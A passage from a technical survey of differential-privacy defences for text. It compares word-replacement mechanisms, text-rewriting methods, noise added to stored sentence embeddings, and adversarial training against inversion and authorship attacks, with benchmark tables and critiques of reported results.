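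The actual protection is better than these bounds suggest, because they assume the noise lies exactly along the line between the words. At ε = 1, an observer who sees the noisy vector and knows that the original was one of two nearest neighbours picks the right one 57% of the time, although the bound allows a factor of 330. At ε = 10, the observer is right 95% of the time.

Feyisetan and colleagues reported a loss of less than 2% when training sentiment classifiers on film reviews. They altered either the training texts or the test texts, never both, which is an easier test than altering both. They also ran a membership-inference attack on search queries and measured its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The AUC was 0.04 at ε = 12, 0.36 at ε = 23, 0.85 at ε = 35 and 0.98 at ε = 52. The values below 0.5 don't indicate extra privacy, because an attacker could reverse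 the ranking and turn an AUC of 0.04 into 0.96.

### Mahalanobis noise, TEM and SanText

The Mahalanobis mechanism stretches the noise along the directions in which the vocabulary varies most, so that a word in a sparse region is more likely to be replaced. In the benchmark, this raised the share of words replaced at ε = 10 from 79% to 89%, and accuracy on film reviews fell from 75.0% to 67.9%.

*TEM* (Carvalho, Vasiloudis and Feyisetan, 2021) chooses the replacement word directly instead of using a noisy vector. Every word within a chosen distance of the original gets a weight of e^(−εd/2), where d is its distance from the original. The original word has a distance of 0, so its weight is 1. All words further away share a single entry, and if that entry is selected, TEM picks one of them at random.

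As ε rises, these weights make TEM switch abruptly from usually replacing a word to nearly always keeping it. At ε = 1, a neighbour 5.8 away has a weight of about 0.055, and hundreds of thousands of such words together far outweigh the original word. At ε = 5, that neighbour's weight is one in two million, so even the whole vocabulary together weighs less than the original word. Carvalho and colleagues compared TEM with the original mechanism on film reviews at ε = 2. Accuracy was 75% with TEM and 52% with the original mechanism, and a membership-inference attack did no better than guessing against either. They also concluded that TEM's formal privacy is no longer significant from ε = 4 upwards.

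SanText picks each replacement with probability proportional to the same weight, e^(−εd/2), but has no distance limit. In theory, it should therefore produce almost the same output as a TEM with a large limit.

### The 2024 benchmark

Meisenbacher and colleagues tested seven mechanisms with vectors of 50, 100 and 300 dimensions on two tasks, judging whether a film review is positive and sorting news items into four topics. For each setting, they replaced words in both the training and test texts, then trained a small recurrent network, a design older than BERT. They report accuracy, which suits these balanced datasets. The results for 300 dimensions are below.

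| Mechanism | Reviews: ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | News: ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | Review words replaced at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.5 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 0% |
| Feyisetan and colleagues | 50.9 | 56.8 | 75.0 | 51.3 | 69.6 | 82.5 | 79% |
| Mahalanobis | 52.0 | 54.1 | 67.9 | 53.1 | 68.3 | 85.8 | 89% |
| Vickrey | 53.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 | 46.3 | 69.7 | 81.9 | 93% |
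| TEM | 50.3 | 81.9 | 83.2 | 60.1 | 84.0 | 81.8 | 0.1% |
| SanText | 71.2 | 68.9 | 69.4 | 73.2 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 59% |
| Gumbel | 81.6 | 81.1 | 81.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 84.7 | 71% |
| SynTF | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 83.7 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 78% |

Random guessing would score 50% on the reviews and 25% on the news. Three mechanisms still add noise to a vector: the original, Mahalanobis, and Vickrey, which picks between the two words nearest to the noisy vector. Their scores follow the same S-shaped curve as with Laplace noise. Topic classification on the news degrades less than sentiment classification, probably because many words in a news item indicate its topic.

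TEM's high scores at ε = 5 and 10 are weak evidence of how well classifiers work on private text, because TEM left at least 98% of the words in the reviews unchanged. The original mechanism has a similar problem with 50-dimensional vectors. At ε = 10, its noise has an average length of only 5. Two-thirds of the words stayed the same, and accuracy was 77.4%, compared with 77.3% without a defence.

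Gumbel and SynTF replaced most words but kept most of the accuracy. SynTF draws synonyms from a dictionary, and Gumbel chooses from a small random number of close neighbours. In 100 runs on the same word, Gumbel produced about 14 different replacements, compared with about 72 for the original mechanism at ε = 10. In the film review, Gumbel turned "sorry" into "embarrassed", "disappointed" or "ashamed", depending on the run. These replacements preserve the sentiment, but they also retain a good deal of information about the original word.

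Several of the flat rows are doubtful evidence about ε. At ε = 1, the benchmark's formula for Gumbel's noise takes the logarithm of a negative number, so the runs can't have followed it as printed. SanText should have returned nearly every word unchanged at ε = 10, as TEM did, but it replaced 59% of words. TEM's listed distance limit of 0.5 would have made it return random words almost every time, so the actual limit was probably larger.

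In 17 of the 126 settings, the classifier scored higher with a defence than without one. Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest that word replacement might make classifiers more robust, but with test sets of 2,000 and 4,000 texts, most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers ran no attacks and measured privacy only through word statistics, such as how often a word changes.

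### Replacing phrases instead of words

A collocation is a group of words that often occur together, such as "good morning". Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes (2024), in *A Collocation-based Method for Addressing Challenges in Word-level Metric Differential Privacy*, trained vectors for a vocabulary that includes millions of two- and three-word collocations. The original mechanism can then replace a whole phrase at once, which takes fewer random draws per text and lets the output differ in length from the input.

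They tested it with DeBERTa-v3, a successor to BERT, on four tasks from GLUE, a standard set of English-language tests. The tasks were judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC) and whether one text implies another (RTE). The scores below are micro F1, which equals accuracy when every text has exactly one label. In the phrase column, each phrase gets the same budget as a single word, so the total budget for the text is smaller.

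| Task | No defence | Always naming the commonest class | Words, ε = 10 | Words, ε = 50 | Phrases, ε = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 85.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| SST-2 | 94.3 | 50.9 | 56.7 | 76.1 | 93.2 |
| MRPC | 85.3 | 68.4 | 69.7 | 70.8 | 80.7 |
| RTE | 71.0 | 52.7 | 52.2 | 54.0 | 51.5 |

When words were replaced one at a time, the CoLA classifier learned nothing at any ε, because the replacements destroy the grammar that the task tests. It lost 16 points, compared with 38 on SST-2 at ε = 10, but those 16 points were its entire advantage over a classifier that had learned nothing.

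Phrases do better than words in this table partly because the two methods used different vectors, so the same ε does not mean the same amount of noise. At ε = 10, the average similarity between the original and altered texts was 0.65 with phrases and 0.18 with words, where identical texts score 1.

A fairer comparison holds the attacker's success constant. On Trustpilot reviews, an attacker trained on altered texts guessed the author's gender with an F1 of 60.5 against words at ε = 50, and 61.3 against phrases at ε = 5 when the phrases shared the text's full budget. The sentiment classifier's macro F1 was 68.6 with words and 83.4 with phrases. Phrases do seem to help, at least on that dataset. (The study labels the attacker's scores macro F1 as well, but many of them sit at exactly 57.9, which fits accuracy for an attacker that always names one gender. Macro F1 for a constant answer can't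 exceed 50.)

Word replacement did worst on Yelp reviews by ten frequent authors. The sentiment classifier stayed at its floor, a macro F1 of 48.1, at every ε from 0.1 to 50. An attacker could still identify the author with an F1 of 56 to 62, down from 90.6. The method left common words such as "the" and "but" in place and kept the word count the same, and both can help identify a writer.

### Spending the budget unequally

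A surname usually reveals more than a preposition, so it may make sense to add more noise to it. In *Spend Your Budget Wisely*, Meisenbacher, Lee and Matthes (2025) scored each word with five measures, including its part of speech, whether it belongs to a name, and how much the text's meaning changes without it. Words with high scores get a smaller share of the text's total ε, and therefore more noise. They compared this with an equal split for two methods, 1-Diffractor and DP-BART. 1-Diffractor arranges the vocabulary in sorted lists and adds noise to a word's position. DP-BART adds noise to a language model's internal representation of a text, from which the model writes a new version.

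On the Yelp reviews, always answering "positive" gives a micro F1 of 93.5, and the undefended sentiment classifier reached only about 95.1.

| Method and budget | Sentiment F1, equal split | Sentiment F1, unequal split | Author attack F1, equal split | Author attack F1, unequal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Diffractor, ε = 0.5 per word | 95.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 88.4 |
| 1-Diffractor, ε = 1 per word | 94.7 | 94.5 | 92.7 | 92.9 |
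| DP-BART, ε = 1,000 per text | 94.0 | 93.5 | 61.2 | 37.3 |

With DP-BART, the unequal split made the author much harder to identify but reduced the sentiment classifier to its floor. With 1-Diffractor at ε = 0.5, the classifier lost about two-thirds of its small margin over the floor, and the attacker's score fell by less than four points. On Trustpilot, at ε = 1 per word, sentiment F1 fell from 98.9 to 98.6, while the gender attacker's score rose from 63.9 to 68.3, which could be due to variation between training runs.

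Meisenbacher and colleagues argue that unequal budgets often improve the trade-off, based on a "relative gain" score that compares each F1 with guessing. For Yelp, they set the guessing score at 96.65, which is the positive-class F1 of always answering "positive", not the micro F1. Even the undefended classifier scores lower, so the relative gains for Yelp are unreliable.

The stated total budget is also not a proven bound on privacy loss. The rule that the words' budgets add up to the total assumes that the private text doesn't influence how the budget is divided, but here the text determines the split.

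### Rewriting whole texts

Replacing words one at a time ignores context. Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes (2025), in *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting*, tested methods that use a language model to rewrite the text. Their own method, PrivFill, removes one sentence at a time and has the model fill the gap using the surrounding sentences. They ran it with and without noise, so the performance lost to noise can be separated from the performance lost to rewriting. They also tested DP-BART and DP-Prompt, in which a model paraphrases the text while choosing its words partly at random.

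| Method | BBC news, 5 topics | arXiv abstracts, 10 subjects | DocNLI, does one text imply another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 98.5 | 46.6 | 86.9 |
| PrivFill, no noise | 98.2 | 42.2 | 73.4 |
| PrivFill, ε = 2 per token | 96.6 | 34.7 | 71.7 |
| PrivFill, ε = 1.33 per token | 90.0 | 31.5 | 69.5 |
| DP-Prompt, ε = 2 per token | 88.2 | 34.8 | 60.1 |
| DP-BART, ε = 1,000 per text | 89.4 | 30.8 | 76.5 |

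The scores are micro F1. On DocNLI, rewriting alone lowered the score by 13.5 points, because the answer depends on details that a rewritten sentence easily loses. Adding noise at ε = 2 lowered it by less than two more. On the arXiv abstracts, where the floor is about 29.5, noise lowered the score more than rewriting did. Neither lowered the score much on BBC topics.

The noise did make reviewers harder to identify. An attacker trained on rewritten Yelp reviews identified the author with an F1 of 67.1 when PrivFill used no noise, 61.0 at ε = 2 and 35.8 at ε = 1.33. On the original reviews, the F1 was 96.3.

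However, the stated values of ε are probably far too small. PrivFill's noisy version scores every possible next token and samples one with probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature. The budget per token, ε, is twice the range of the scores, divided by T. Meisenbacher and colleagues describe rescaling the scores to lie between 0 and 1, so T = 1 gives ε = 2. The likeliest token would then be at most 2.7 times as probable as the least likely, and with tens of thousands of possible tokens, the text would be almost random. Yet the rewritten news articles had a similarity of 0.65 to the originals, compared with 0.80 without noise. If the runs used the original scores, which span about 103, the budget was about 206 per token. DP-Prompt uses the same sampling rule, so the same doubt applies to it.

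No known study repeats these rewriting tests with an encoder newer than DeBERTa-v3.

### Metric ε and local ε

Critics of metric differential privacy object that its ε is not the same quantity as the ε of local differential privacy. At ε = 10, local differential privacy lets the probability of any output differ by a factor of at most e^10 between any two inputs. The metric version allows a factor of e^58 for two words at the average nearest-neighbour distance in 300-dimensional GloVe, and more for words further apart. Feyisetan and colleagues say that the two values aren't comparable and that they claim no guarantee in the classical sense.

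Asghar and colleagues point out that scaling the noise by the largest distance between any two words would turn the mechanism into an ordinary local differential privacy mechanism. Word-level methods omit this step by design, and including it would greatly reduce classifier performance. Even limiting the ratio of output probabilities between average nearest neighbours to e^10 requires a metric ε of about 1.7, and the film-review classifier performed at chance at ε = 1 and barely better at ε = 5.

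Defenders reply that distant inputs need less protection from being told apart. *Balancing utility and scalability in metric differential privacy* uses the example of location data, where revealing someone's location to within one mile is usually worse than revealing it to within 100 miles. By the same reasoning, a customer may not mind a shop learning that a review is negative as long as the exact wording stays hidden.

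The reply works when the private facts lie in small differences between texts. But distances between word vectors reflect meaning, and words with very different meanings can be equally sensitive. Asghar and colleagues ran a short medical note through the mechanism with 100-dimensional vectors at ε = 10. The mechanism changed "depression" to "evanston" and the surname Gonzalez to Carvalho, but left "Maria", "patient", "clinic", "diagnosed" and "therapy" unchanged. A reader could still tell that a patient named Maria was having therapy.

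Protection also varies from word to word. At the same ε, a word with no close neighbours is more likely to stay unchanged. Asghar and colleagues compare this to adding noise to people's locations and reporting the nearest US state. Someone from Kansas may end up in any of several nearby states, while someone from Hawaii usually lands in the Pacific, where the nearest state is still Hawaii. Some isolated words may be unusual names, which are among the most likely to identify the author.

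## How much noise can a stored sentence embedding take before classification suffers?

A sentiment classifier can tolerate a lot of noise. In a 2025 test on film reviews, Gaussian noise with a larger norm than the embedding lowered F1 by about five points on average and removed most of what an inversion attack had recovered. Twice as much noise lowered F1 by 14 points. On a harder task, judging how two sentences relate, the smaller amount lowered F1 by about 12 points, half of the classifier's lead over random embeddings. Reported F1 was even higher for two differentially private mechanisms in the same test, but noise of the stated size can't produce those scores.

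DPNR, FEDERATE and DP-Forward train the encoder together with the noise, so the encoder can learn to push the classes apart. Stored embeddings are a harder case because the owner of a vector database usually has only the vectors that a ready-made encoder returned. The owner can alter these vectors and train a new classifier on the result, but the distances between the classes are already fixed.

### Gaussian noise with rescaling

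Chen and colleagues tested several defences against their inversion attack, using embeddings from five encoders. T5, GTR, mT5 and multilingual BERT (mBERT) produce embeddings of 768 numbers, and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 (ADA-2) produces embeddings of 1,536. They trained a small feed-forward classifier on each encoder's embeddings for three tasks. SST-2 (film reviews) and Sentiment140 (tweets) are two-class sentiment tasks. In the third task, SNLI, the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each test set has 200 items, so differences of a few points can be due to chance.

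The simplest defence adds independent normal noise with standard deviation λ to every coordinate, then rescales the vector to length 1. In d dimensions, the noise vector has a length of about λ√d and is nearly perpendicular to the embedding. If the embedding has length 1, its cosine similarity with the noisy version is therefore about 1/√(1 + λ²d), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. At λ = 0.05, the noise has a length of about 1.4 in 768 dimensions, giving a cosine of 0.59, and about 2.0 in 1,536 dimensions, giving a cosine of 0.45.

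The table averages the results over the five encoders. It also includes two defences without noise, shuffling and WET.

| Defence | SST-2: F1 | SST-2: Rouge-L | Sentiment140: F1 | Sentiment140: Rouge-L | SNLI: F1 | SNLI: Rouge-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 21.1 | 68.0 | 18.2 | 63.2 | 38.4 |
| Shuffling | 84.0 | 17.6 | 67.3 | 15.1 | 61.6 | 32.5 |
| WET | 83.7 | 19.5 | 65.7 | 16.3 | 57.8 | 35.2 |
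| Gaussian, λ = 0.01 | 83.6 | 18.4 | 66.9 | 15.4 | 62.6 | 35.8 |
| Gaussian, λ = 0.05 | 79.9 | 10.4 | 65.3 | 8.1 | 51.7 | 21.9 |
| Gaussian, λ = 0.1 | 70.5 | 8.9 | 59.9 | 6.8 | 44.0 | 18.7 |
| Gaussian, λ = 0.5 | 55.2 | 7.4 | 52.1 | 5.1 | 34.8 | 14.4 |
| Random embeddings | 56.0 | 6.6 | 48.1 | 5.0 | 40.3 | 12.4 |

Noise of λ = 0.01 barely changes the attack's score or the classifier's. At λ = 0.05, the noise removes about 73% of the attack's lead over random embeddings on SST-2 and about 16% of the classifier's. The losses on the tweets are similar, at 76% and 14%. The trade-off is much worse on SNLI, where the attack loses 63% of its lead and the classifier loses 50%.

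Gaussian noise at these levels gives no useful formal guarantee. Under the exact condition used for DP-Forward, with the allowance δ set to 0.00001, adding noise of λ = 0.05 to vectors of length 1 gives a local ε of about 970. Even λ = 1, at which the classifier learns nothing, gives an ε of about 10. The case for λ = 0.05 therefore depends entirely on how well real attacks work against it.

### Why the classifier outlasts the cosine

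Imagine a line from the average embedding of the negative reviews to that of the positive ones. Noise moves an embedding along this line by about λ, however many coordinates there are. The rest of the noise pushes the embedding sideways, which a linear classifier can ignore. If g is the distance between the two averages and s is the spread of each class along the line, accuracy should be about

Φ( g / (2√(s² + λ²)) ),

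where Φ(z) is again the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Rescaling the vector afterwards changes little, because it shrinks everything by nearly the same factor.

Two measured scores, one without noise and one at λ = 0.1, are enough to calculate g and s for SST-2. For T5, g is 0.21 and s is 0.084. For ADA-2, g is 0.12 and s is 0.043. The formula then predicts the scores in the remaining rows.

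| λ | T5: cosine | T5: predicted | T5: measured F1 | ADA-2: cosine | ADA-2: predicted | ADA-2: measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | used for fit | 89.5 | 1 | used for fit | 92.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 89.3 | 88.0 | 0.93 | 91.4 | 90.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.58 | 85.9 | 87.5 | 0.45 | 82.0 | 82.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | used for fit | 79.0 | 0.25 | used for fit | 70.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 0.05 | 54.8 | 51.4 |
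| 1 | 0.04 | 54.2 | 56.4 | 0.03 | 52.4 | 52.2 |

The fit is surprisingly good for such a crude model. For the other three encoders it misses by up to six points.

ADA-2 has the best F1 of the five encoders without noise but loses the most at λ = 0.1, because its positive and negative reviews lie closer together (0.12 apart, against 0.21 for T5). Its reviews are also more tightly bunched within each class, which is why it does so well without noise. An encoder's clean F1 is therefore a poor guide to how much noise its embeddings can take. ADA-2's 1,536 coordinates lower the cosine, but in this model the number of coordinates doesn't affect the loss in F1.

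Inversion fails at lower noise levels than classification because recovering a review's exact words depends on small differences along hundreds of directions in the embedding, and the noise disturbs all of them. A classifier can tell whether the review is positive from a single direction.

### Shuffling the coordinates, and WET

Shuffling puts the coordinates of the embedding in a random order. F1 barely changed, so Chen and colleagues must have used the same order for every embedding, which lets the classifier learn its weights in that order. A different order for each embedding would have left it almost nothing consistent to learn.

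In theory, shuffling the coordinates should not affect the attack at all, because it only reorders the rows of the attack's linear map. But Rouge-L fell by about three points on SST-2 and six on SNLI, although for T5 on SST-2 the cosine between the mapped embeddings and their targets stayed at 0.936. Chen and colleagues don't explain the drop. Shuffling might still stop an attacker who has no leaked pairs and doesn't know the order.

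Shetty, Xu and Lau designed WET in 2024 as a watermark for companies that sell embeddings, not as a way to hide text. The company multiplies each embedding by a secret matrix, so that every new coordinate mixes old ones, and rescales the result to length 1. The matrix has to be invertible so that the company can later recover the originals and prove that someone copied them. An invertible matrix destroys no information, so the attacker's linear map can undo the multiplication.

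Chen and colleagues call the effect of both methods on classification minimal. That is fair for shuffling, but WET lowered SNLI F1 by more than five points on average, and from 74.8 to 64.5 with ADA-2. In return, WET lowered Rouge-L by only three points. The mixed coordinates are probably harder for a small classifier to learn from in six epochs. The T5 score on SNLI is 62.92 with no defence, with shuffling and with WET, which may be a copying error.

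### LapMech and PurMech

The two private mechanisms tested come from *Sanitizing Sentence Embeddings (and Labels) for Local Differential Privacy* (Du, Yue and colleagues, 2023). Du and Yue also built DP-Forward. Both mechanisms satisfy metric differential privacy for whole sentences and return a vector of length 1.

LapMech, the normalised planar Laplace mechanism, adds noise to the embedding and then rescales the result to length 1. The noise is the same type that Feyisetan and colleagues add to a word vector, and its average length is again m/ε, where m is the number of dimensions. Rescaling can't weaken the privacy guarantee, because it uses only the noisy vector.

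PurMech, the Purkayastha mechanism, draws a replacement directly from the sphere of unit vectors, with probability density proportional to e^(−εθ), where θ is the angle between the replacement and the original. The privacy guarantee holds because, for two originals x and x′ at angles θ and θ′ from the same output, the output's densities differ by a factor of e^(ε(θ′ − θ)), and θ′ − θ can't exceed the angle between x and x′. To sample in m dimensions, the mechanism draws θ from a density proportional to sin^(m−2)(θ)·e^(−εθ), then picks a random unit vector ξ at right angles to x and returns cos(θ)·x + sin(θ)·ξ.

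In high dimensions, the factor sin^(m−2)(θ) pushes the angle towards 90°, because almost the whole surface of a sphere lies nearly at right angles to any given point. At ε = 10 and m = 768, the most likely angle is about 89°. LapMech adds noise with an average length of 76.8 to an embedding of length 1. With either mechanism, the output has a cosine of only about 0.013 with the original.

Du and colleagues found in pilot runs that classifiers using PurMech on 768 dimensions failed to converge even at ε = 50. They therefore used one linear map to reduce the embedding's dimensions before adding noise and another to restore the original size afterwards, and they trained both maps along with BERT. They added noise to both the training and test embeddings. The table gives accuracy on SST-2 at ε = 10.

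| Dimensions when noise is added | No noise | LapMech | PurMech | Highest possible accuracy with LapMech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 93.4% | 92.1% | 92.4% | 99% |
| 32 | 92.4% | 88.3% | 88.5% | 96% |
| 64 | 92.7% | 83.3% | 80.5% | 89% |
| 128 | 92.4% | 75.6% | 75.3% | 81% |
| 256 | 92.3% | 67.9% | 66.6% | 73% |
| 512 | 92.9% | 63.0% | 51.0% | 67% |
| 768 | 92.1% | 55.2% | 50.9% | 64% |

The last column gives the highest accuracy any classifier could reach on two equally common classes. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, when they point in opposite directions. LapMech noise has a standard deviation of about √(m+1)/ε along the line between them, so no classifier can separate the classes with accuracy above Φ(ε/√(m+1)). Du and colleagues' LapMech results stay below this ceiling at every size and fall as it falls, which is good evidence that their noise was as strong as they state.

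LapMech noise at ε = 10 lowers the classification score by about one point when sentence embeddings have 16 dimensions, but makes classification almost impossible when they have 768. The results for IMDb film reviews and for QNLI, which asks whether a passage answers a question, follow the same pattern. At 16 dimensions, LapMech scored higher than PurMech at ε = 4 and below, by up to 14 points on QNLI, while PurMech was slightly ahead above ε = 8.

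The map to 16 dimensions learns to keep the information useful for one task, so its output is no longer a general-purpose embedding that a company could also use for search. Accuracy on that one task doesn't measure this loss. Du and colleagues warn that some more complicated tasks lose accuracy when the map outputs very few dimensions, for example fewer than 10.

The guarantee is also weaker than ε = 10 suggests. It weakens as the distance between two mapped texts grows, and training tends to move the classes far apart. Two vectors of length 1 can be up to 2 apart in a straight line, the distance LapMech uses, or π apart in angle, the distance PurMech uses. An ε of 10 therefore amounts to an ordinary local privacy budget of 20 for LapMech and about 31 for PurMech. For training texts the budget triples, because users send a freshly noised version in each of three epochs.

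Measured leakage was lower than those budgets suggest. An attacker correctly guessed a film's genre from undefended embeddings 65.9% of the time. At ε = 8, under either mechanism, the attacker answered "action" every time and was right 27.6% of the time. The map may explain part of this drop, since 16 numbers trained on sentiment can hold little information about genre. Du and colleagues don't say whether the undefended embeddings in this comparison had also passed through the map.

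*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) describes the Laplace version of this noise as widely used for embeddings. *STAMP* (2026) perturbs only the direction of each token's embedding, as PurMech does for sentences, but its noise density depends on the cosine of the angle instead of the angle itself. It then outputs the token nearest in angle. This density has the same problem in high dimensions. With the concentration set to 10 in 768 dimensions, the average cosine with the original is again about 0.013.

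### Scores that are too good for the noise

Chen and colleagues took their privacy budgets for LapMech and PurMech from Du and colleagues. The table compares their LapMech results for ADA-2 on SST-2 with the highest accuracy possible when the noise is added to the test embeddings. The last two columns are averages over the five encoders.

| ε | SST-2, ADA-2, LapMech: F1 | Highest possible in 1,536 dimensions | Highest possible in 16 dimensions | Sentiment140, LapMech: F1 | Sentiment140, PurMech: F1 |
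|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 51% | 60% | 51.4 | 52.4 |
| 4 | 79.0 | 54% | 84% | 60.5 | 62.6 |
| 8 | 90.5 | 58% | 97% | 65.0 | 66.1 |
| 12 | 94.5 | 62% | over 99% | 67.3 | 66.6 |
| No defence | 92.0 | – | – | 68.0 | 68.0 |

At ε = 12, the noise on an ADA-2 embedding should be 128 times as long as the embedding, yet F1 is 94.5, higher than without a defence. With this much noise, accuracy should be at most 62%, even if the encoder placed all positive reviews at one point and all negative reviews at the opposite point. With ADA-2's actual gap of 0.12 between positive and negative reviews, accuracy should be about 51%.

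The Gaussian results from the same study conflict with its LapMech results. In this many dimensions, the two kinds of noise are nearly the same, since each is a vector with a random direction and an almost constant length. Gaussian noise at λ = 1 has a length of about 39 and reduced ADA-2's F1 to 52.2. LapMech noise at ε = 12 is more than three times as long, yet apparently did no harm. Chen and colleagues can't have applied both to the same embeddings in the same way.

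In both the February 2025 preprint and the July 2025 conference version, the PurMech half of the SST-2 table repeats the Sentiment140 results, with mT5 and ADA-2 swapped, so the study's PurMech scores for SST-2's film reviews are missing. The Sentiment140 averages above come from Chen and colleagues' table for that dataset, after correcting a one-row shift in mBERT's results.

### Noise in the training data and noise at use

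One possible explanation is that LapMech noise was added only to the training embeddings. A classifier learns from many examples, so independent noise averages out. SST-2 has 59,560 training sentences, or about 29,800 per class, and averaging that many embeddings reduces the noise by a factor of about 170. At ε = 12, the noise along the line between ADA-2's classes would shrink from 3.3 to 0.019, well below the gap of 0.12. The classifier could then learn to separate positive from negative even though each training embedding looks like pure noise, and apply what it learned to clean test embeddings. Noise in the other 1,535 directions would make what it learns less accurate, but still useful.

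A classifier labelling a customer review that arrives after training has only one noisy embedding to work from. The noise can't average out across examples, so it has to be small enough in that one vector for the classifier to label it correctly.

Du and colleagues' work on labels shows how well training tolerates noise. To hide the labels too, they flipped each one at random with a probability set by a second privacy budget. At a budget of 0.5, the strictest they describe, this flips 38% of the training labels. Across all tasks and budgets, accuracy fell by 1 to 19 points. By comparison, flipping 38% of a perfect classifier's answers after training would lower its accuracy by 38 points.

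The Gaussian scores in the ALGEN study must include noise added when the classifier was used. If noise of λ = 1 had been added only to the training data, averaging would have reduced it to about 0.006, and F1 probably would not have dropped to the floor.

Training-only noise explains the LapMech results less well than it first appears. Sentiment140 has about 1.6 million training tweets, 27 times the number of training sentences in SST-2, so averaging should reduce the noise about five times as much. If the classifiers used the full training sets, ε = 1 on the tweets should be about as harmful as ε = 5 on SST-2's film reviews. But ADA-2 scored 79.0 on the film reviews at ε = 4 and only 52.8 on the tweets at ε = 1, no better than guessing. A narrower gap between the tweet classes doesn't seem to be the reason, because Gaussian noise of λ = 0.1 lowered ADA-2's score on the tweets by less than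 three points.

The scores fit better with noise added after a reduction to 16 dimensions, as Du and colleagues did. All four ADA-2 scores lie below the 16-dimension ceiling and rise with it, and the size of the training set would matter much less under that explanation. An error in the scale of the noise could produce a similar curve. Chen and colleagues don't say which embeddings received the noise or whether they reduced the dimensions first, so the question remains open.

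Until someone settles this, the LapMech scores aren't evidence that a full-size stored embedding can take noise at ε = 12 without hurting classification. The safer guide is the 55.2% that Du and colleagues got at 768 dimensions and ε = 10, even with an encoder that could adapt to the noise.

### Did the defences fail to stop inversion?

Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the defences protects embeddings adequately while keeping them useful. For LapMech and PurMech, they base this on Rouge-L staying above a quarter of its undefended value. With T5 on SST-2 at ε = 12, for example, Rouge-L is 6.78, which is 27% of the undefended 25.06.

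On SST-2, the paper's own random embeddings score a Rouge-L of 6.57, which is 26% of the undefended score. LapMech's Rouge-L, averaged over the encoders, stays between 6.4 and 6.7 at every ε from 1 to 12. On SNLI, individual LapMech and PurMech scores range from 10.9 to 13.4, and random embeddings score 12.4. The attack's decoder writes fluent English whatever it receives, and two English sentences often share a few common words in the same order. A quarter of the original Rouge-L is therefore roughly what an attacker would get with no information from the embedding. The claim that a quarter remains also doesn't hold for every encoder, since T5 on Sentiment140 falls to 19% of its undefended score.

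By this measure, LapMech and PurMech stopped the attack completely. The attack score and the F1 of 94.5 may not describe the same embeddings, though the result would be remarkable if they did. The cosine between the attacker's mapped embeddings and their targets was also close to zero throughout, as one would expect if the attack ran on full-size vectors dominated by noise. To reach that F1, the classifier clearly received embeddings that retained more information.

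The conclusion holds for shuffling, WET and weak Gaussian noise, which left the attack with most of its advantage. But it understates how well Gaussian noise of λ = 0.05 protects embeddings used for sentiment classification, at least against this attack. A better attacker would probably recover more, for instance by removing noise first or collecting more leaked pairs, since noise averages out in the attacker's training data too.

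A low Rouge-L score can also hide a serious leak, because a reconstruction that gets only one surname right scores almost nothing. Chen and colleagues measured how well their attack recovered names, dates, organisations and other entities from a set of web texts, and found an overall F1 between 19.7 and 23.9, depending on the encoder. They measured this only on undefended embeddings, so nobody knows how many of those details the attack would recover with noise of λ = 0.05.

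## Do trained defences keep more F1 than random noise?

Trained defences usually keep more F1 than random noise, but the evidence that they hide as much is weaker. In a 2024 comparison on film-review sentences, a trained defence called Eguard kept sentiment accuracy at 93.8%, compared with 94.3% without a defence and at most 60.7% under two kinds of noise. However, the comparison used noise at only one strength, which left little information for the classifier to use. Trained defences also have no guarantee against untested attackers.

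CAPE's base-task results below are F1 scores, while most of the others are accuracy or similarity scores.

### Gradient reversal

Gradient reversal trains the classifier alongside a simulated attacker, a second small network that tries to predict a private fact such as the author's gender. Both work from the same embedding. In the version that Plant and colleagues describe, each training step works as follows:

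1. Shared layers turn a batch of reviews into embeddings.
2. The classifier predicts the ratings, and the attacker predicts the genders.
3. Each of these two networks adjusts its own weights to reduce its own errors.
4. Both networks send a gradient back to the shared layers. Training applies the classifier's gradient as usual but reverses the sign of the attacker's, so the embedding changes in a way that helps the classifier and hurts the attacker.

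The combined loss is

L = −log P(y | x) − λ log P(¬z | x),

where y is the correct rating, z is the correct gender, P(¬z | x) is the probability that the attacker gives to the wrong gender, and λ sets how much hiding gender matters.

With λ = 1, the second term is 2.30 when the attacker gives the correct gender a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 at 0.1. The loss therefore keeps falling after the attacker is reduced to guessing, and is lowest when the attacker is confidently wrong. An attacker that is always wrong about a two-way attribute can recover it by reversing every answer, so the lowest loss doesn't mean the attribute is private. The simulated attacker is updated throughout training, but a low attacker score at the end may only mean that it hasn't adapted to the model's latest changes.

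Trained defences can leave performance on the base task almost unchanged. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks for Neural Representations of Text* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reran Coavoux and colleagues' version of this penalty on Trustpilot reviews from five countries, using small recurrent networks. Sentiment accuracy was between 1.1 points lower and 1.8 points higher than without a defence.

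### Cross-gradient training

Shankar and colleagues proposed cross-gradient training in 2018 to help classifiers cope with unfamiliar kinds of data. It also uses a simulated attacker, but only to create extra training examples. For each embedding x, training computes the direction that most increases the attacker's error and moves a copy of x that way:

x′ = x + s · ∇ₓL_attacker(x, z).

The classifier then learns to give x and x′ the same rating, by minimising

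(1 − α) · L_rating(x, y) + α · L_rating(x′, y).

Plant and colleagues set the step size s to 5 and α to 0.5, so both copies count equally. If the attacker is trying to predict gender, x′ is roughly the review as someone of another gender might have written it, and its rating should not change.

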